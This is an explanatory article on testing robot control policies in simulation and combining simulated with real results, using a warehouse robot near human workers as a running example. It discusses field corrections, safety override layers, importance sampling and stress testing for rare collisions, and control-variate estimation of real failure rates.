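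Hemo and colleagues propose resetting the simulator to each recorded real state and repeating the same action. The method uses the simulated results to reduce random noise in the estimates, and subtracts their average so that the simulator's bias cancels. In most tests it did at least as well as plain mixing, and its gains were clearest when the simulator was least accurate. However, the "real" robots were also simulated, with different gravity, friction or body dimensions. The method also needs the exact real state, which would be hard to obtain in an aisle where people are moving behind shelves.

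### MolmoBot and training without real data

Ai2's engineers trained MolmoBot's policies without any real robot data, using 1.7 million simulated demonstrations generated by scripted motion planners. They then compared MolmoBot with π0.5, a policy that Physical Intelligence had trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data. In pick-and-place tests in four real settings, with 120 trials per policy, MolmoBot succeeded 79.2 percent of the time and π0.5 39.2 percent.

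The difference is much too large to be due to chance. *MolmoB0T* attributes it to the data, because a policy with the same architecture as π0, an older Physical Intelligence model, also did better when trained on Ai2's simulated data than on real data. But that policy succeeded only 46.5 percent of the time. MolmoBot's own architecture and training procedure must therefore account for much of its lead.

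This result covers rigid objects on a table. The evidence for opening doors is far weaker. In nine real trials, Ai2's mobile robot grasped the handle four times and opened the door twice, though hardware faults interfered. The same kind of specialist door-opening policy succeeded 77.7 percent of the time in simulation. Ai2's results for mobile picking and drawer opening come only from simulation.

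The paper's real-robot experiments only partly support Krishna's confidence in variety, which The Decoder's *Ai2 releases new robotics models trained entirely in simulation* also reports. Picking improved as demonstrations rose from 10,000 to 50,000. Adding more types of object soon stopped helping on the real robot, and adding more environments made little difference. Each of these tests had only 30 trials, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

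A policy that fails one pick in five needs close supervision, and *MolmoB0T* doesn't report how often failures were dangerous. The paper acknowledges that reliable deployment may still require data from the workplace, including failures and human interventions.

### Learning from corrections in the field

A policy trained by imitation drifts into situations that no demonstration covered, so the most useful new demonstrations start from its own mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell turned this idea into a procedure called DAgger in 2011. Engineers run the current policy, ask an expert what the right action would have been in each state it reached, add the answers to the training data and retrain on all of it. They then repeat this with the new policy. If the expert could recover from any single mistake with limited added error, total error grows roughly in proportion to the length of a run rather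 than to its square.

In its original form, DAgger lets an unfinished policy keep making mistakes while the expert only labels them. This is acceptable in simulation or an empty aisle but not beside a worker. People also find it hard to say exactly how far to turn a wheel without feeling the robot respond. In human-gated DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, a person watches the robot, takes control when it gets into trouble, and hands control back afterwards. The training data include the person's actions during the takeover.

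The timing of the takeover limits what the policy can learn. Suppose a supervisor stops a robot 40 centimeters from a worker, but the robot should have started braking at 80. The correction demonstrates an emergency stop but not the earlier braking. If engineers treat the whole recording as good behavior, they also train the policy to approach too fast. They can instead rebuild the scene in simulation, start two seconds earlier, and produce a demonstration in which the robot slows down in time.

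Physical Intelligence's method RECAP learns from corrections and from the robot's unaided attempts. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, start with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and repeat three steps:

1. Robots attempt the task. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes take over to correct it.
2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until success. If an action leads to faster progress than predicted, it has a high advantage.
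3. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with a label stating whether each action's advantage was positive or negative. In operation, the robot always receives the label "positive", so it favors the better actions.

The label lets the policy learn from failures without imitating them. Amin and colleagues mark every human correction as positive, assuming that experts always correct well, though they acknowledge that even experts can't guarantee this. A developer should therefore review takeovers before training on them, especially since sudden operator movements can cause accidents.

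RECAP more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for espresso making and for folding varied laundry, compared with fine-tuning the same model only on demonstrations. It also roughly halved the failure rate. For T-shirts and shorts, the robots made 300 attempts per round without human corrections, and two rounds increased hourly output by 50 percent. For box assembly, they made 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with corrections in each round. Hourly output fell after the first round but reached twice its original level after the second. A developer can't assume that each round of field training improves a policy.

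In another test, Amin and colleagues tried to stop the policy from folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the policy succeeded 97 percent of the time. That is encouraging for the warehouse developer, who might want to remove one specific dangerous behavior. But the researchers could start every attempt from a position that often caused the mistake, and nobody may repeatedly place a person in front of a robot to do the same.

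None of these results measures safety. RECAP's reward subtracts one point per time step and a large amount for a failed task, so it encourages speed and has no separate term for coming close to a person. If the warehouse developer used this reward unchanged, the policy could learn to brake later, because late braking saves time and seldom makes a pick fail. The developer would need to penalize contacts and near misses, and count a pick that endangers somebody as a failure even if the box arrives.

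### Keeping rare safety cases in the training data

Routine data can outnumber near misses so heavily that the policy rarely trains on them. Suppose the developer trains on 200 near misses and a million routine runs, in batches of 256. If the developer samples evenly from all the runs, a near miss appears in only about one batch in 20. Reserving 5 percent of each batch for near misses puts about 13 in every batch, but over 100,000 batches each one is repeated about 6,400 times. The policy may then memorize the particular workers and aisles in those examples.

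The developer can instead turn each near miss into hundreds of simulated variants, with different walking speeds, clothing, lighting and loads. MolmoBot used a simple form of reweighting for a different purpose, to teach the policy to recover from failed attempts. Its demonstrations included failures followed by retries, and the retries were sampled three times as heavily as ordinary moments.

If heavy reweighting makes near misses 5 percent of training when they are only 0.02 percent of routine work, the policy may brake for people who aren't there. Sudden stops can injure people too, so the developer should add harmless situations that look similar to near misses, such as a coat hanging on a shelf.

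Fine-tuning can also make a policy lose behavior it learned earlier. If the developer fine-tunes it only on the latest quarter's picking data, its response to a kneeling worker may change unintentionally. Amin and colleagues keep all the data collected for a task and restart each round from the original pretrained model, which they found useful for avoiding drift. The warehouse developer could do the same, and test each new version on a fixed set of near misses that it never uses for training. It should report the results separately for each type of danger, because worse performance on one type would barely affect the total.

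### Safety layers that override the policy

No training method guarantees that a policy will respond correctly to every person. A safety layer checks each command before it reaches the motors and replaces it if it is too dangerous. For the warehouse robot, a simple rule permits a command only if the robot could still stop in time after carrying it out:

g ≥ vt + v²/(2b) + m

Here g is the gap to the nearest person, m is a safety margin, and the other two terms are the stopping distance from the brake tests. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, a braking rate of 2 m/s² for a fully loaded robot and a margin of 10 centimetres, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s needs a gap of 81 centimetres. If the rule also allows for a person walking towards it at 1.2 m/s, the required gap rises to 1.83 metres. The larger gap protects more people but makes the robot slow down often in busy aisles.

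More elaborate layers choose the permitted command closest to the policy's original command, so the robot may steer or slow slightly instead of stopping. Either way, engineers can inspect and test a short rule much more thoroughly than a large neural network. The rule still depends on the measured braking delay and rate, and on a scanner that detects the person.

That dependence limits how much protection the layer adds. Suppose the policy fails to stop in one in every 10,000 encounters, and the layer fails in one in every 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in 10 million encounters. But if half of the policy's failures happen because the scanner misses the worker, and the layer relies on the same scanner, both would fail together about once in 20,000 encounters, or 500 times as often.

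If the safety layer is active during training and the policy isn't penalized when the layer intervenes, the policy may learn to drive at full speed and rely on the layer to brake. The robot then depends in ordinary work on a layer meant as a last resort. The developer should penalize each intervention and also test the policy with the layer switched off, using dummies. Stopping isn't always the right override. An arm that freezes while pressing a hand against a shelf keeps pressing, so it may need to move back or release its force.

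### Guarantees from a bounded gap

Engineers can sometimes prove that a controller will be safe if they have a reliable limit on the simulator's error. They add the largest possible error to every prediction and design a controller that still avoids obstacles. A single limit for all situations would have to cover the worst one and could make the robot needlessly cautious in all the others.

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, therefore use a limit that varies with the robot's state and command. They compare simple equations of motion, f, with a detailed simulator, f̂, that includes random effects w:

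|E[f̂ᵢ(x, u, w)] − fᵢ(x, u)| ≤ γᵢ(x, u)

Here x is the robot's state, u is the command, and i is one part of the state, such as position along the floor. The simulation-gap function γ is an upper bound on the difference between the simple prediction and the average result in the detailed simulator.

To find γ for a small wheeled robot, the researchers sampled states throughout its workspace and ran every command 1,000 times from each state in the simulator Gazebo. They fitted the smallest function that covered all the measured differences, then added allowances for random variation and for the states between samples. They then used software to design a controller that would reach a target and avoid obstacles despite any error within the limit. An earlier controller, designed without accounting for randomness, collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs, while the new one had no collisions in 1,000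 runs.

The guarantee is narrower than that result might suggest, because the "real" system is Gazebo, which is itself a simulator. The experiment measures the gap between simple equations and a more detailed simulation, not between simulation and a physical robot. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that Gazebo closely approximates reality and leave measurements on real data to future work.

The stated guarantee of 95.95 percent applies to the robot's average path, not to each run. If the average path passes 10 centimetres from an obstacle and individual runs typically deviate by 10 centimetres to either side, about one run in six will hit it. The percentage is the confidence in the calculated limits, so it doesn't mean that 4 percent of runs will collide. The proof limits the sampling error for one state and command at a time, but a run passes through many states, and the paper doesn't show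 that all those limits hold at once with the same confidence.

A more modest guarantee may be more useful for the warehouse. The developer could measure hard stops on real robots with different loads and floors, calculate an upper bound on stopping distance from the results, and use that bound in the safety layer. If the measurements cover the conditions in service, the layer will stop the robot before it reaches anyone the scanner detects far enough away. Covering people the scanner misses would require a separate bound on detection failures, which is much harder to establish.

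## Searching simulation for rare failures and confirming them

Collisions that get past both the trained policy and its safety layer should be very rare, so the developer has to look for them deliberately. The simplest way is to simulate random situations, but this is slow. If a fraction p of runs end in a collision and the developer simulates N runs, the relative standard error of the estimated rate is about

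1/√(Np)

An error of 10 percent requires Np = 100, or about 100 collisions. At one collision per million runs, that takes 100 million runs. If each run needs 10 seconds of computing, a cluster of 1,000 processor cores would take about 12 days, and it would have to repeat the runs for every new version of the policy.

### Importance sampling

Engineers can save most of this time by making dangerous situations more common in the simulation than they really are, then correcting for it. Let P(x) be the real probability of situation x, q(x) the probability in the altered simulation, and I(x) equal 1 if the run ends in a collision and 0 if it doesn't. The collision rate is

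p = Σ P(x) I(x) = Σ q(x) × [P(x)/q(x)] × I(x)

The developer can therefore draw situations from q, weight each collision by W = P/q, and divide the total by the number of runs. This method is called importance sampling. *Adaptive Importance Sampling for Probabilistic Validation of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Gietelink, De Schutter and Verhaegen, 2006) used it to test driver-assistance systems, with simulation results guiding the choice of q.

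Suppose a warehouse robot hits a worker only if the worker steps out less than half a metre ahead and the scanner drops out at that moment. Each event has a probability of one in 1,000 per encounter, so if they are independent, the collision rate is one per million encounters. The developer simulates encounters in which each event happens half the time. A quarter of the runs then end in a collision, and each collision has a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or 0.000004. If 75 of 300 runs end in a collision, the estimate is 75/300 × 0.000004, or one in a million. Its relative error is 10 percent, the same as for 100 million random runs at the original probabilities.

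A poor choice of q can make the estimate badly wrong without any visible sign. Suppose three encounters per million involve a worker kneeling in the robot's path, and the robot also hits every one of these workers. The true collision rate is then four per million. If the developer didn't think of kneeling workers and left them at their natural frequency, there is less than one chance in 1,000 that any of the 300 runs will include one. The developer will almost certainly report one collision per million, with an apparent error of 10 percent.

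If the sample does include a kneeling worker at an ordinary distance with the scanner working, that collision has a weight of about 4 and raises the estimate above 1 percent, more than 3,000 times the true rate. Mathematicians call importance sampling unbiased because such rare, huge overestimates balance the more common underestimates on average, but a developer who runs the test once will usually get an underestimate. If q gives some type of collision a probability of zero, even the average is wrong.

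Long runs add another difficulty because a run's weight is the product of the weights at all its steps. Slightly changing the probabilities at hundreds of steps can therefore give a few runs enormous weights that dominate the result. It is usually better to change the probabilities at only a few decisive moments.

### Searching for the most likely failure

Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* distinguishes three goals: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The first is enough when engineers only want examples of failures to fix. They can start from an ordinary aisle scene, change the worker's speed and timing a little, and keep the changes that bring the robot closer to the worker. This kind of optimization usually reaches a collision much sooner than random simulation.

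However, many of the collisions it finds may be irrelevant. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that an oncoming car can always swerve into another car's lane at the last moment, and no driving system could avoid that crash. Their method therefore looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. A reinforcement-learning program controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as wind or the movements of other vehicles, and receives these rewards:

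- at every step, the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose
- at the end, a bonus if the system failed, or a penalty equal to the miss distance if it didn't

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so once the program can cause a failure, it gets a higher reward for finding a more likely way to cause one. Until then, the miss distance guides the search by showing which attempts came closest to failure.

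Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision and tells them to climb or descend. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, making 2,000 attempts at each, and found a near collision in 18 of them. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilots took to respond to the first warning. As a result, one aircraft was below the other when it began to climb. They reported such findings to the team developing the system.

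The program chose the pilots' movements to cause trouble, so the 18 percent isn't a failure rate. In a random simulation of nearly 6 million encounters from the same statistical model, with a later version of ACAS X, about one in 5,700 ended in a near collision, roughly a thousandth of the share that the search found. For the 82 encounters where the search found no near collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether one was impossible or the search had missed it.

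Knowing the most likely failure doesn't give a rate either. Suppose one kind of collision can happen in only one way, with a probability of one in a billion. Another can happen in 10,000 slightly different ways, each with a probability of one in 10 billion. The second kind is 1,000 times as common overall, but the search would return the first.

A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and rewards the search for finding failures that happen in one but not the other. This would suit the warehouse developer, who most wants to know in which situations the new policy hits somebody and the old one doesn't.

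Later work has improved the search. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found more probable failures, and found them more efficiently, than the tree search used for aircraft. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, warn that such search programs tend to keep exploiting failures they have already found and cover too few others. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, combine searching for failures with estimating their probability. They fit a statistical model of where the system fails and use it to choose further simulations.

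### Learning which traffic to simulate

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023) used a neural network to learn the sampling distribution for driving tests. Feng, Sun and colleagues first built a traffic model from large sets of recordings of ordinary driving. For every surrounding car, the model gives the probability of each possible maneuver at each tenth of a second, and these probabilities supply P.

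The network then sets the probability that the most threatening car nearby will make a dangerous maneuver, such as cutting in. All other cars follow the traffic model, as does this one most of the time. The reward comes from the formula for the estimate's variance, so the network learns to cause crashes in a way that keeps the weighted estimate precise.

Crashes are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning gets almost no useful signal from them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained the network only on moments when another car's maneuver could noticeably change the chance of a crash. In the basic two-lane highway test, this removed 99.8 percent of the time steps. They call the method dense reinforcement learning because each remaining step contains much more information.

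The researchers compared the number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 percent:

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Learned traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
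| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

In the first test, the simulated car crashed about once in 310 runs with the learned traffic and once in 6.3 million with ordinary traffic. After weighting, the two estimates agreed within the precision of the test, as did the rates for each type of crash. This is strong evidence that the weighting worked, because the comparison used 234 million ordinary runs. The table leaves out the computing needed to train the network, but the researchers reused the first test's network for a second driving model without retraining and still gained a factor of about 1,000.

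They also showed that the network underestimated the crash rate when it learned only from crashes that its own choices produced. A network that never chooses a certain maneuver never encounters the crashes that maneuver would cause, just as the warehouse developer's test never included kneeling workers. Feng and colleagues avoided this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that chose the dangerous maneuver 1 percent of the time.

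### The mixed-reality track test

In the track tests, a real Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware drove among virtual cars on closed tracks in Michigan. A computer tracked the real car's position, moved the virtual cars around it, and sent their positions back to it by radio. The real car braked and steered in response, and could hit a virtual car without damaging anything.

Because the car's software received the virtual cars' positions directly, the crash rate reflects how the car plans and moves but not how well it detects other vehicles. The tests also used a simpler traffic model, partly based on the Intelligent Driver Model, because the full model would still have required around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group. The speed-ups on the tracks are therefore not directly comparable with those in the simulator.

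Feng and colleagues write that results in their simulated ordinary traffic can represent a car's real-world safety, but they didn't compare the traffic model's crash rate with one measured on public roads. Their experiments compare two ways of sampling the same model. If real drivers cut in dangerously ten times as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of such crashes will be about ten times too low, however many simulations the researchers run. They also varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, and left conditions such as weather to future work.

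*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) extends the approach by using dense reinforcement learning to adapt the test environment. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites such searches as a reason to give a learning program continuous guidance about risk instead of a signal only at crashes, which are rare. Feng told Michigan Engineering (2023) that the method could also help validate medical robots and aircraft. To use it in a warehouse, the developer would first need a model of how workers move around robots, and few warehouses have recordings comparable to those available for driving.

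### What the weights can't correct

Importance sampling corrects for the difference between the altered simulation and the original one, but not for errors in the original. If the simulated scanner always detects dark trousers, the runs in which a real robot would miss a worker wearing them will all end safely, and they will add nothing to the estimated collision rate however they are weighted.

A search can also make a simulator's errors more prominent. In some of the near collisions that Lee and colleagues found, simulated pilots first flew in the opposite direction to the one ACAS X had advised, which real pilots don't normally do. The search turned up these cases because the statistical model allowed this behavior and it led to near collisions.

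The same can happen with physics. Suppose the warehouse simulator miscalculates the force on a box wedged between the arm and a shelf, and sends the box flying at a worker once in 10 million random runs. A million random runs would probably not include this error. A search program rewarded for hitting workers might find it on the first day and then return hundreds of versions of it. Most simulated failures can be false alarms even in random runs, and the proportion may be higher among failures found by a search.

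### Confirming a simulated failure

Suppose the developer's search returns 2,000 collisions. Many will be nearly identical, so engineers should first group them by cause, comparing what the scanner detected, when the policy commanded a stop, and which part of the robot touched the person. If this leaves 40 groups, they can examine a few examples from each and discard those with obvious simulation errors, such as a person walking through a shelf.

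Developers should then repeat each simulated failure with different random numbers and small changes in speed and position. A collision that disappears when the worker stands 1 centimetre further away may still be real, but it is probably rarer than one that still happens after a change of 20 centimetres. Next, they can run the failures in a second simulator with separately modeled brakes and sensors. If the robot collides in only one simulator, they shouldn't discard the case, because either simulator may be wrong. They can prioritize cases that fail in both for physical testing and add a random sample of the others.

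Engineers can bring in real equipment step by step:

| Test | Real | Simulated | Faults it can confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The robot's computer | Sensor readings, the robot's body, people | Commands that arrive too late |
| Mixed reality | The whole robot, in an empty hall | People and the sensor readings they produce | Weak brakes, skidding, a swinging load |
| Dummy on a rail | The robot, its sensors and a physical obstacle | Nothing, but the dummy doesn't react | Missed detections as well |

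Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that labels such as "hardware-in-the-loop" don't specify which parts are real, so the developer should record those parts for every test and measure the delay that the test equipment adds. In Feng and colleagues' track tests, the radio link's delay averaged 33 milliseconds. A warehouse robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels about 5 centimetres in that time, enough to turn a narrow miss into a collision.

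Mixed reality is most useful where the person's reaction matters, because a virtual worker can step back, stumble or walk towards the robot without danger. A dummy is better for testing whether the sensors detect somebody, such as a worker kneeling beside a pallet.

Physical tests need repeating, just as simulated ones do. If the real robot collides in 30 percent of repetitions, nine runs give a 96 percent chance of seeing at least one collision.

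### Choosing physical tests with a cheaper system

Nine runs for each of several dozen cases would take weeks, so the developer has to choose. In August 2026, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, proposed a method that uses a cheap system, such as a simulator, to choose tests for an expensive one, such as a real robot. It starts with a few random tests on the expensive system and then repeats these steps:

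1. Train a small model on the expensive tests so far to predict how badly the system will do in a new situation.
2. Pick out situations that differ from those already tested.
3. Adjust the model's predictions for these with results from the cheap system in similar situations. The less closely the two systems' results vary together there, the smaller the adjustment.
4. From the situations with a predicted failure, test a varied batch on the expensive system.

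The researchers report that their method found up to twice as many failures as other methods with the same number of expensive tests. They tried it on four tasks, only one of which used real hardware. In that task, a four-legged Unitree Go2 received commands to move at different speeds, and a run counted as a failure if the robot followed them badly. The cheaper substitute for the real robot was a simulated one with a different controller. In 30 real tests, repeated with two random starting points, their method found failures in about 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for an earlier method called BAMS. The new method also found severe failures in about 20 percent of tests, while BAMS found none.

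With so few tests, the difference between 60 and 50 percent could easily be due to chance. The failures were also not dangerous in themselves. The robot was moving inside a square of cardboard boxes, and at high speeds it came close enough to them that its obstacle avoidance stopped it. A warehouse operator would probably count that as the safety system working.

The benefit of the system that took fewer resources to run depended on how well it predicted the more demanding one. For driving, these were tests on fixed recordings and closed-loop simulation, both using nuPlan. About 32 percent of the tests the method chose revealed a failure, compared with 21 to 23 percent of randomly chosen tests. Without the results from the fixed recordings, the figure was 35 percent, so the improvement over random testing came from the learned model and the search for variety. The recordings may have helped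 the method find a wider range of severe failures, but that difference was within the variation between runs.

The correlation between the easily obtained results and the model's predictions was only about 0.15 in the regions where the driving system failed. It was about 0.5 in another task, which paired real road images with synthetic copies. The easily obtained results helped more in that task, raising the share of tests that revealed a failure from 14 to 24 percent. Parashar and colleagues also acknowledge that their model can be biased, because it learns from tests that the method selected.

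If the warehouse developer has time to test 60 situations with the dummy, it could choose 30 with this method and 30 at random from those the robot passed in simulation. The first 30 would probably reveal more failures, but only the random 30 could show how often the robot fails a physical test after passing in simulation, because they weren't chosen for being dangerous.

### Separating training failures from test failures

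Confirmed failures are valuable training data. *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms* (2022) uses failures from such a search to improve a driving policy. But as with near misses, the developer has to keep some failures out of training to test the new policy.

The developer should split the failures between training and testing by group, not by individual run. Suppose physical tests confirm 24 groups containing 1,200 simulated runs in total. If the developer picks 400 runs at random for testing, almost every one will closely resemble a run used for training, and the new policy may pass because it has memorized the training runs. If the developer sets aside eight whole groups instead, the tests can show whether training on a worker who steps out from a shelf also helps with one who kneels beside a pallet. When engineers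 study a failure in one of these eight groups and change the policy to fix it, that group becomes training data and they need a new group for testing.

Passing the reserved cases doesn't give a failure rate, and the retrained policy may fail in new ways. The developer has to repeat the search with the retrained policy and check that the sampling distribution still covers its weaknesses. One check is to estimate the rate of a more common event, such as coming within 0.3 metres of a person, from both weighted and ordinary random runs. If the two estimates differ by more than chance can explain, the weighted estimate of the collision rate isn't reliable.

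## Combining simulated and real results in one estimate

Once the warehouse developer has tested a policy both on the real robot and in simulation, it needs to combine the results into one failure rate. Suppose it picks 200 situations at random from those in which a worker steps into the robot's path. It stages each one with the real robot and a dummy, and counts a failure if the robot stops less than 30 centimetres from the dummy. The robot fails 30 of the 200 tests, or 15 percent. In simulations of 5,000 other situations of the same kind, it fails 450 times, or 9 percent.

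If the developer pooled the results, the estimate would reflect the simulator's failure rate much more than the robot's, because the simulations outnumber the real tests by 25 to 1. The pooled data contain 480 failures in 5,200 trials, or 9.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 8.4 to 10 percent. The real tests alone give an interval of 10 to 20 percent. The pooled interval is narrower only because there are so many simulations, and adding another 50,000 would narrow it further without making the estimate more accurate.

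### Correcting the simulation with pairs

To correct the simulator's error, the developer also simulates each of the 200 staged situations:

| | Fails in simulation | Passes in simulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot fails | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Real robot passes | 2 | 168 | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

In these pairs, the simulated robot fails 10 percent of the time and the real one 15 percent, so the simulator's rate is 5 percentage points too low. Adding 5 points to the 9 percent failure rate in the 5,000 further simulations gives an estimated real failure rate of 14 percent.

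To see why this works, let F be the real result in a situation (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass) and G the simulated result in the same situation. The true failure rate μ is the average of F over all situations, and

μ = E[F] = E[G] + E[F − G]

The developer estimates the first term from the k further simulations and the second from the n pairs:

μ̂ = average of G over the k simulations + average of (F − G) over the n pairs

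The simulator's error cancels on average, however large it is, so a bad simulator makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

The same calculation also corrects for chance in which situations were staged. The simulated robot fails 10 percent of the staged situations and 9 percent of the others, which suggests that the 200 staged situations were slightly harder than usual. The 15 percent failure rate measured on the real robot is therefore probably a little too high, so the calculation lowers it to 14 percent.

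Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. They introduced it in 2023 for problems such as classifying galaxies, where people label a few images and a computer model labels the rest.

### How much the simulations are worth

Applying the full correction for luck isn't always best, because a poor simulator is a poor guide to which situations are hard. The method of control variates multiplies the correction by a coefficient β:

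μ̂ = F̄ − β(Ḡ_pairs − Ḡ_further)

Here F̄ is the average real result, and the two Ḡ terms are the average simulated results in the pairs and in the further simulations. With β at 0, the developer ignores the simulator, and with β at 1, the formula is the same as the earlier one. The variance is smallest when β = k/(k+n) × Cov(F, G)/Var(G), where Cov(F, G) measures how far the two results vary together. It is then

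Var(μ̂) = (1/n) × (1 − k/(k+n) × ρ²) × Var(F)

Var(F) is the variance of the real results across situations, and ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results for the same situation. Without simulations, the variance of the estimate would be Var(F)/n, so the middle bracket is the fraction of that variance that remains with them.

The correlation between simulated and real results in the table of pairs is 0.7. With 200 pairs and 5,000 further simulations, the variance of the combined estimate is about 53 percent of the variance from the real tests alone, so the estimate is as precise as one from about 378 real tests (200/0.53). The combined estimate is 14.2 percent, give or take 3.6 points, compared with 15 percent, give or take 5 points, from the real tests alone.

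| Correlation | Real tests that 200 pairs are worth, with 5,000 further simulations | With unlimited simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 219 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 263 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 378 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 904 | 1,053 |
| 0.99 | 3,472 | 10,050 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the 5,000 simulations save the developer only 19 real tests, and running more would barely help. Improving the simulator would help far more, but only if it got better at predicting which situations are hard. Correcting a constant error would not help, because a simulator that overstates every distance by exactly 10 centimetres has the same correlation with reality as a perfect one.

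Published correlations between simulated and real results often compare averages across tasks rather than the outcomes of individual trials. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and real scores, but each of its 22 data points is the average for one robot on one task. A robot might succeed at an easy task in nine trials out of ten and at a hard one in three out of ten, both in simulation and in reality. The averages would then match perfectly even if the simulator could not predict which trials of a given task will fail. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) also warns that a world model can rank policies correctly and still be a poor control variate.

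### Sim2Val and SureSim

The largest reported savings in real samples come from driving. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Nvidia researchers, used a neural reconstruction simulator to rebuild 138 real drives through intersections. The researchers recorded the nearest distance to another vehicle in each real drive and its simulated copy, and found a correlation of 0.995 between the two. Combining these pairs with 781 further simulations cut the variance of the estimated average distance by 83 percent, making the estimate as precise as one from about 807 real drives.

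Because the correlation was so high, the number of simulations was the main limit. Even a perfect simulator would have made the pairs worth only 919 real samples, the total number of scenes. The high correlation isn't very surprising, because the simulator rebuilt recorded drives and the same policy drove in both the real world and the simulator.

The same study found almost no benefit for a four-legged robot. The robot's errors in following speed commands in 200 real runs had a correlation of only 0.07 with its errors in simulated copies of those runs. The researchers then used 50 of the pairs to train a network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but those 50 pairs could no longer be used in the estimate, and its variance fell by only 6 percent. The paper equates the gain with 38 percent more real tests, which seems to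 leave out the pairs used for training. Judging by the variances, about 6 percent more real tests would have had the same effect.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested a similar method, SureSim, on a robot arm. They wanted to know how well a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate would handle other objects. They scored it on 60 real objects and on simulated copies built from photographs, then added up to 700 other simulated objects. The correlation between real and simulated scores was about 0.7, and SureSim saved over 25 percent of the real trials. For a second policy, a fine-tuned version of π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20 percent.

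When the researchers left out the hardest starting position, the savings disappeared. The second policy's average real score was 0.98 out of 1, and the correlation between real and simulated scores was about −0.05. The variance of the real scores was 0.014, while the variance of the real-minus-simulated differences was 0.029. SureSim always applies the full correction, so the simulations only added noise here. A β near zero would have avoided this, but only by ignoring the simulator. This result is a concern for safety testing, because a robot fit for service should also succeed almost every time.

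Badithela and colleagues raised the correlation between simulated and real results without extra real trials by giving the policy the same random seed in both settings and averaging 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions around each real starting point. Averaging helps whenever results depend partly on chance. Suppose the real robot fails 30 percent of the time in half of the situations and never in the other half. A perfect simulator, run once per situation, would have a correlation of only 0.18 with a single real trial. Averaging many simulated runs would raise this to at most 0.42, because no simulator can predict the part of a real result that is due to chance.

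### The dispute over confidence intervals

A developer needs to turn a variance into a confidence interval before using it in a safety decision, and researchers disagree about how to do that. Prediction-powered inference usually assumes that the estimate is approximately normally distributed, as *PERRY* (2025) explains. That approximation improves with the number of trials and can be poor with a few dozen paired trials.

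SureSim's intervals are valid for any number of trials, provided that the scores have a known range, such as 0 to 1. Badithela and colleagues checked this on artificial data with a known true average. With 100 pairs and up to 10,000 additional simulations, SureSim's intervals contained the true average at least as often as their stated confidence level in every setting. The intervals from Sim2Val's control-variate method contained it too rarely in several settings, mostly those where they were narrower than SureSim's, and their coverage got worse as the number of simulations grew.

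The control-variate method estimates β and the variance from the same small set of pairs. If the variance estimate is too low, the interval is too narrow, and adding simulations narrows it further. Luo and colleagues acknowledge a very small bias from reusing the pairs and suggest using separate data to remove it.

The width of a confidence interval also depends on the formula used. Sim2Val allows either a normal approximation or Chebyshev's inequality, which makes fewer assumptions but gives much wider intervals. A Chebyshev interval extends 4.5 standard errors to each side at 95 percent confidence and 100 at 99.99 percent, compared with about 2 and 4 for the normal approximation. SureSim's intervals also widen much more slowly than Chebyshev's as confidence increases, which helps when a safety decision requires very high confidence.

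Evidence from another field suggests that the simpler intervals are good enough when the data include enough failures. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (Iyanda and Arief, 2026) applied control variates to simulated power failures. When each estimate included about 20 failures, the 95 percent intervals contained the true rate in 92 to 98 percent of repetitions. With only about two failures, they contained it too rarely. The warehouse example has 30 real failures, so a normal approximation is probably acceptable there. With far fewer, the developer should use intervals like SureSim's, which will be wider.

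### Why rare failures resist the method

Iyanda and Arief also derive the correlation for results that are simply pass or fail:

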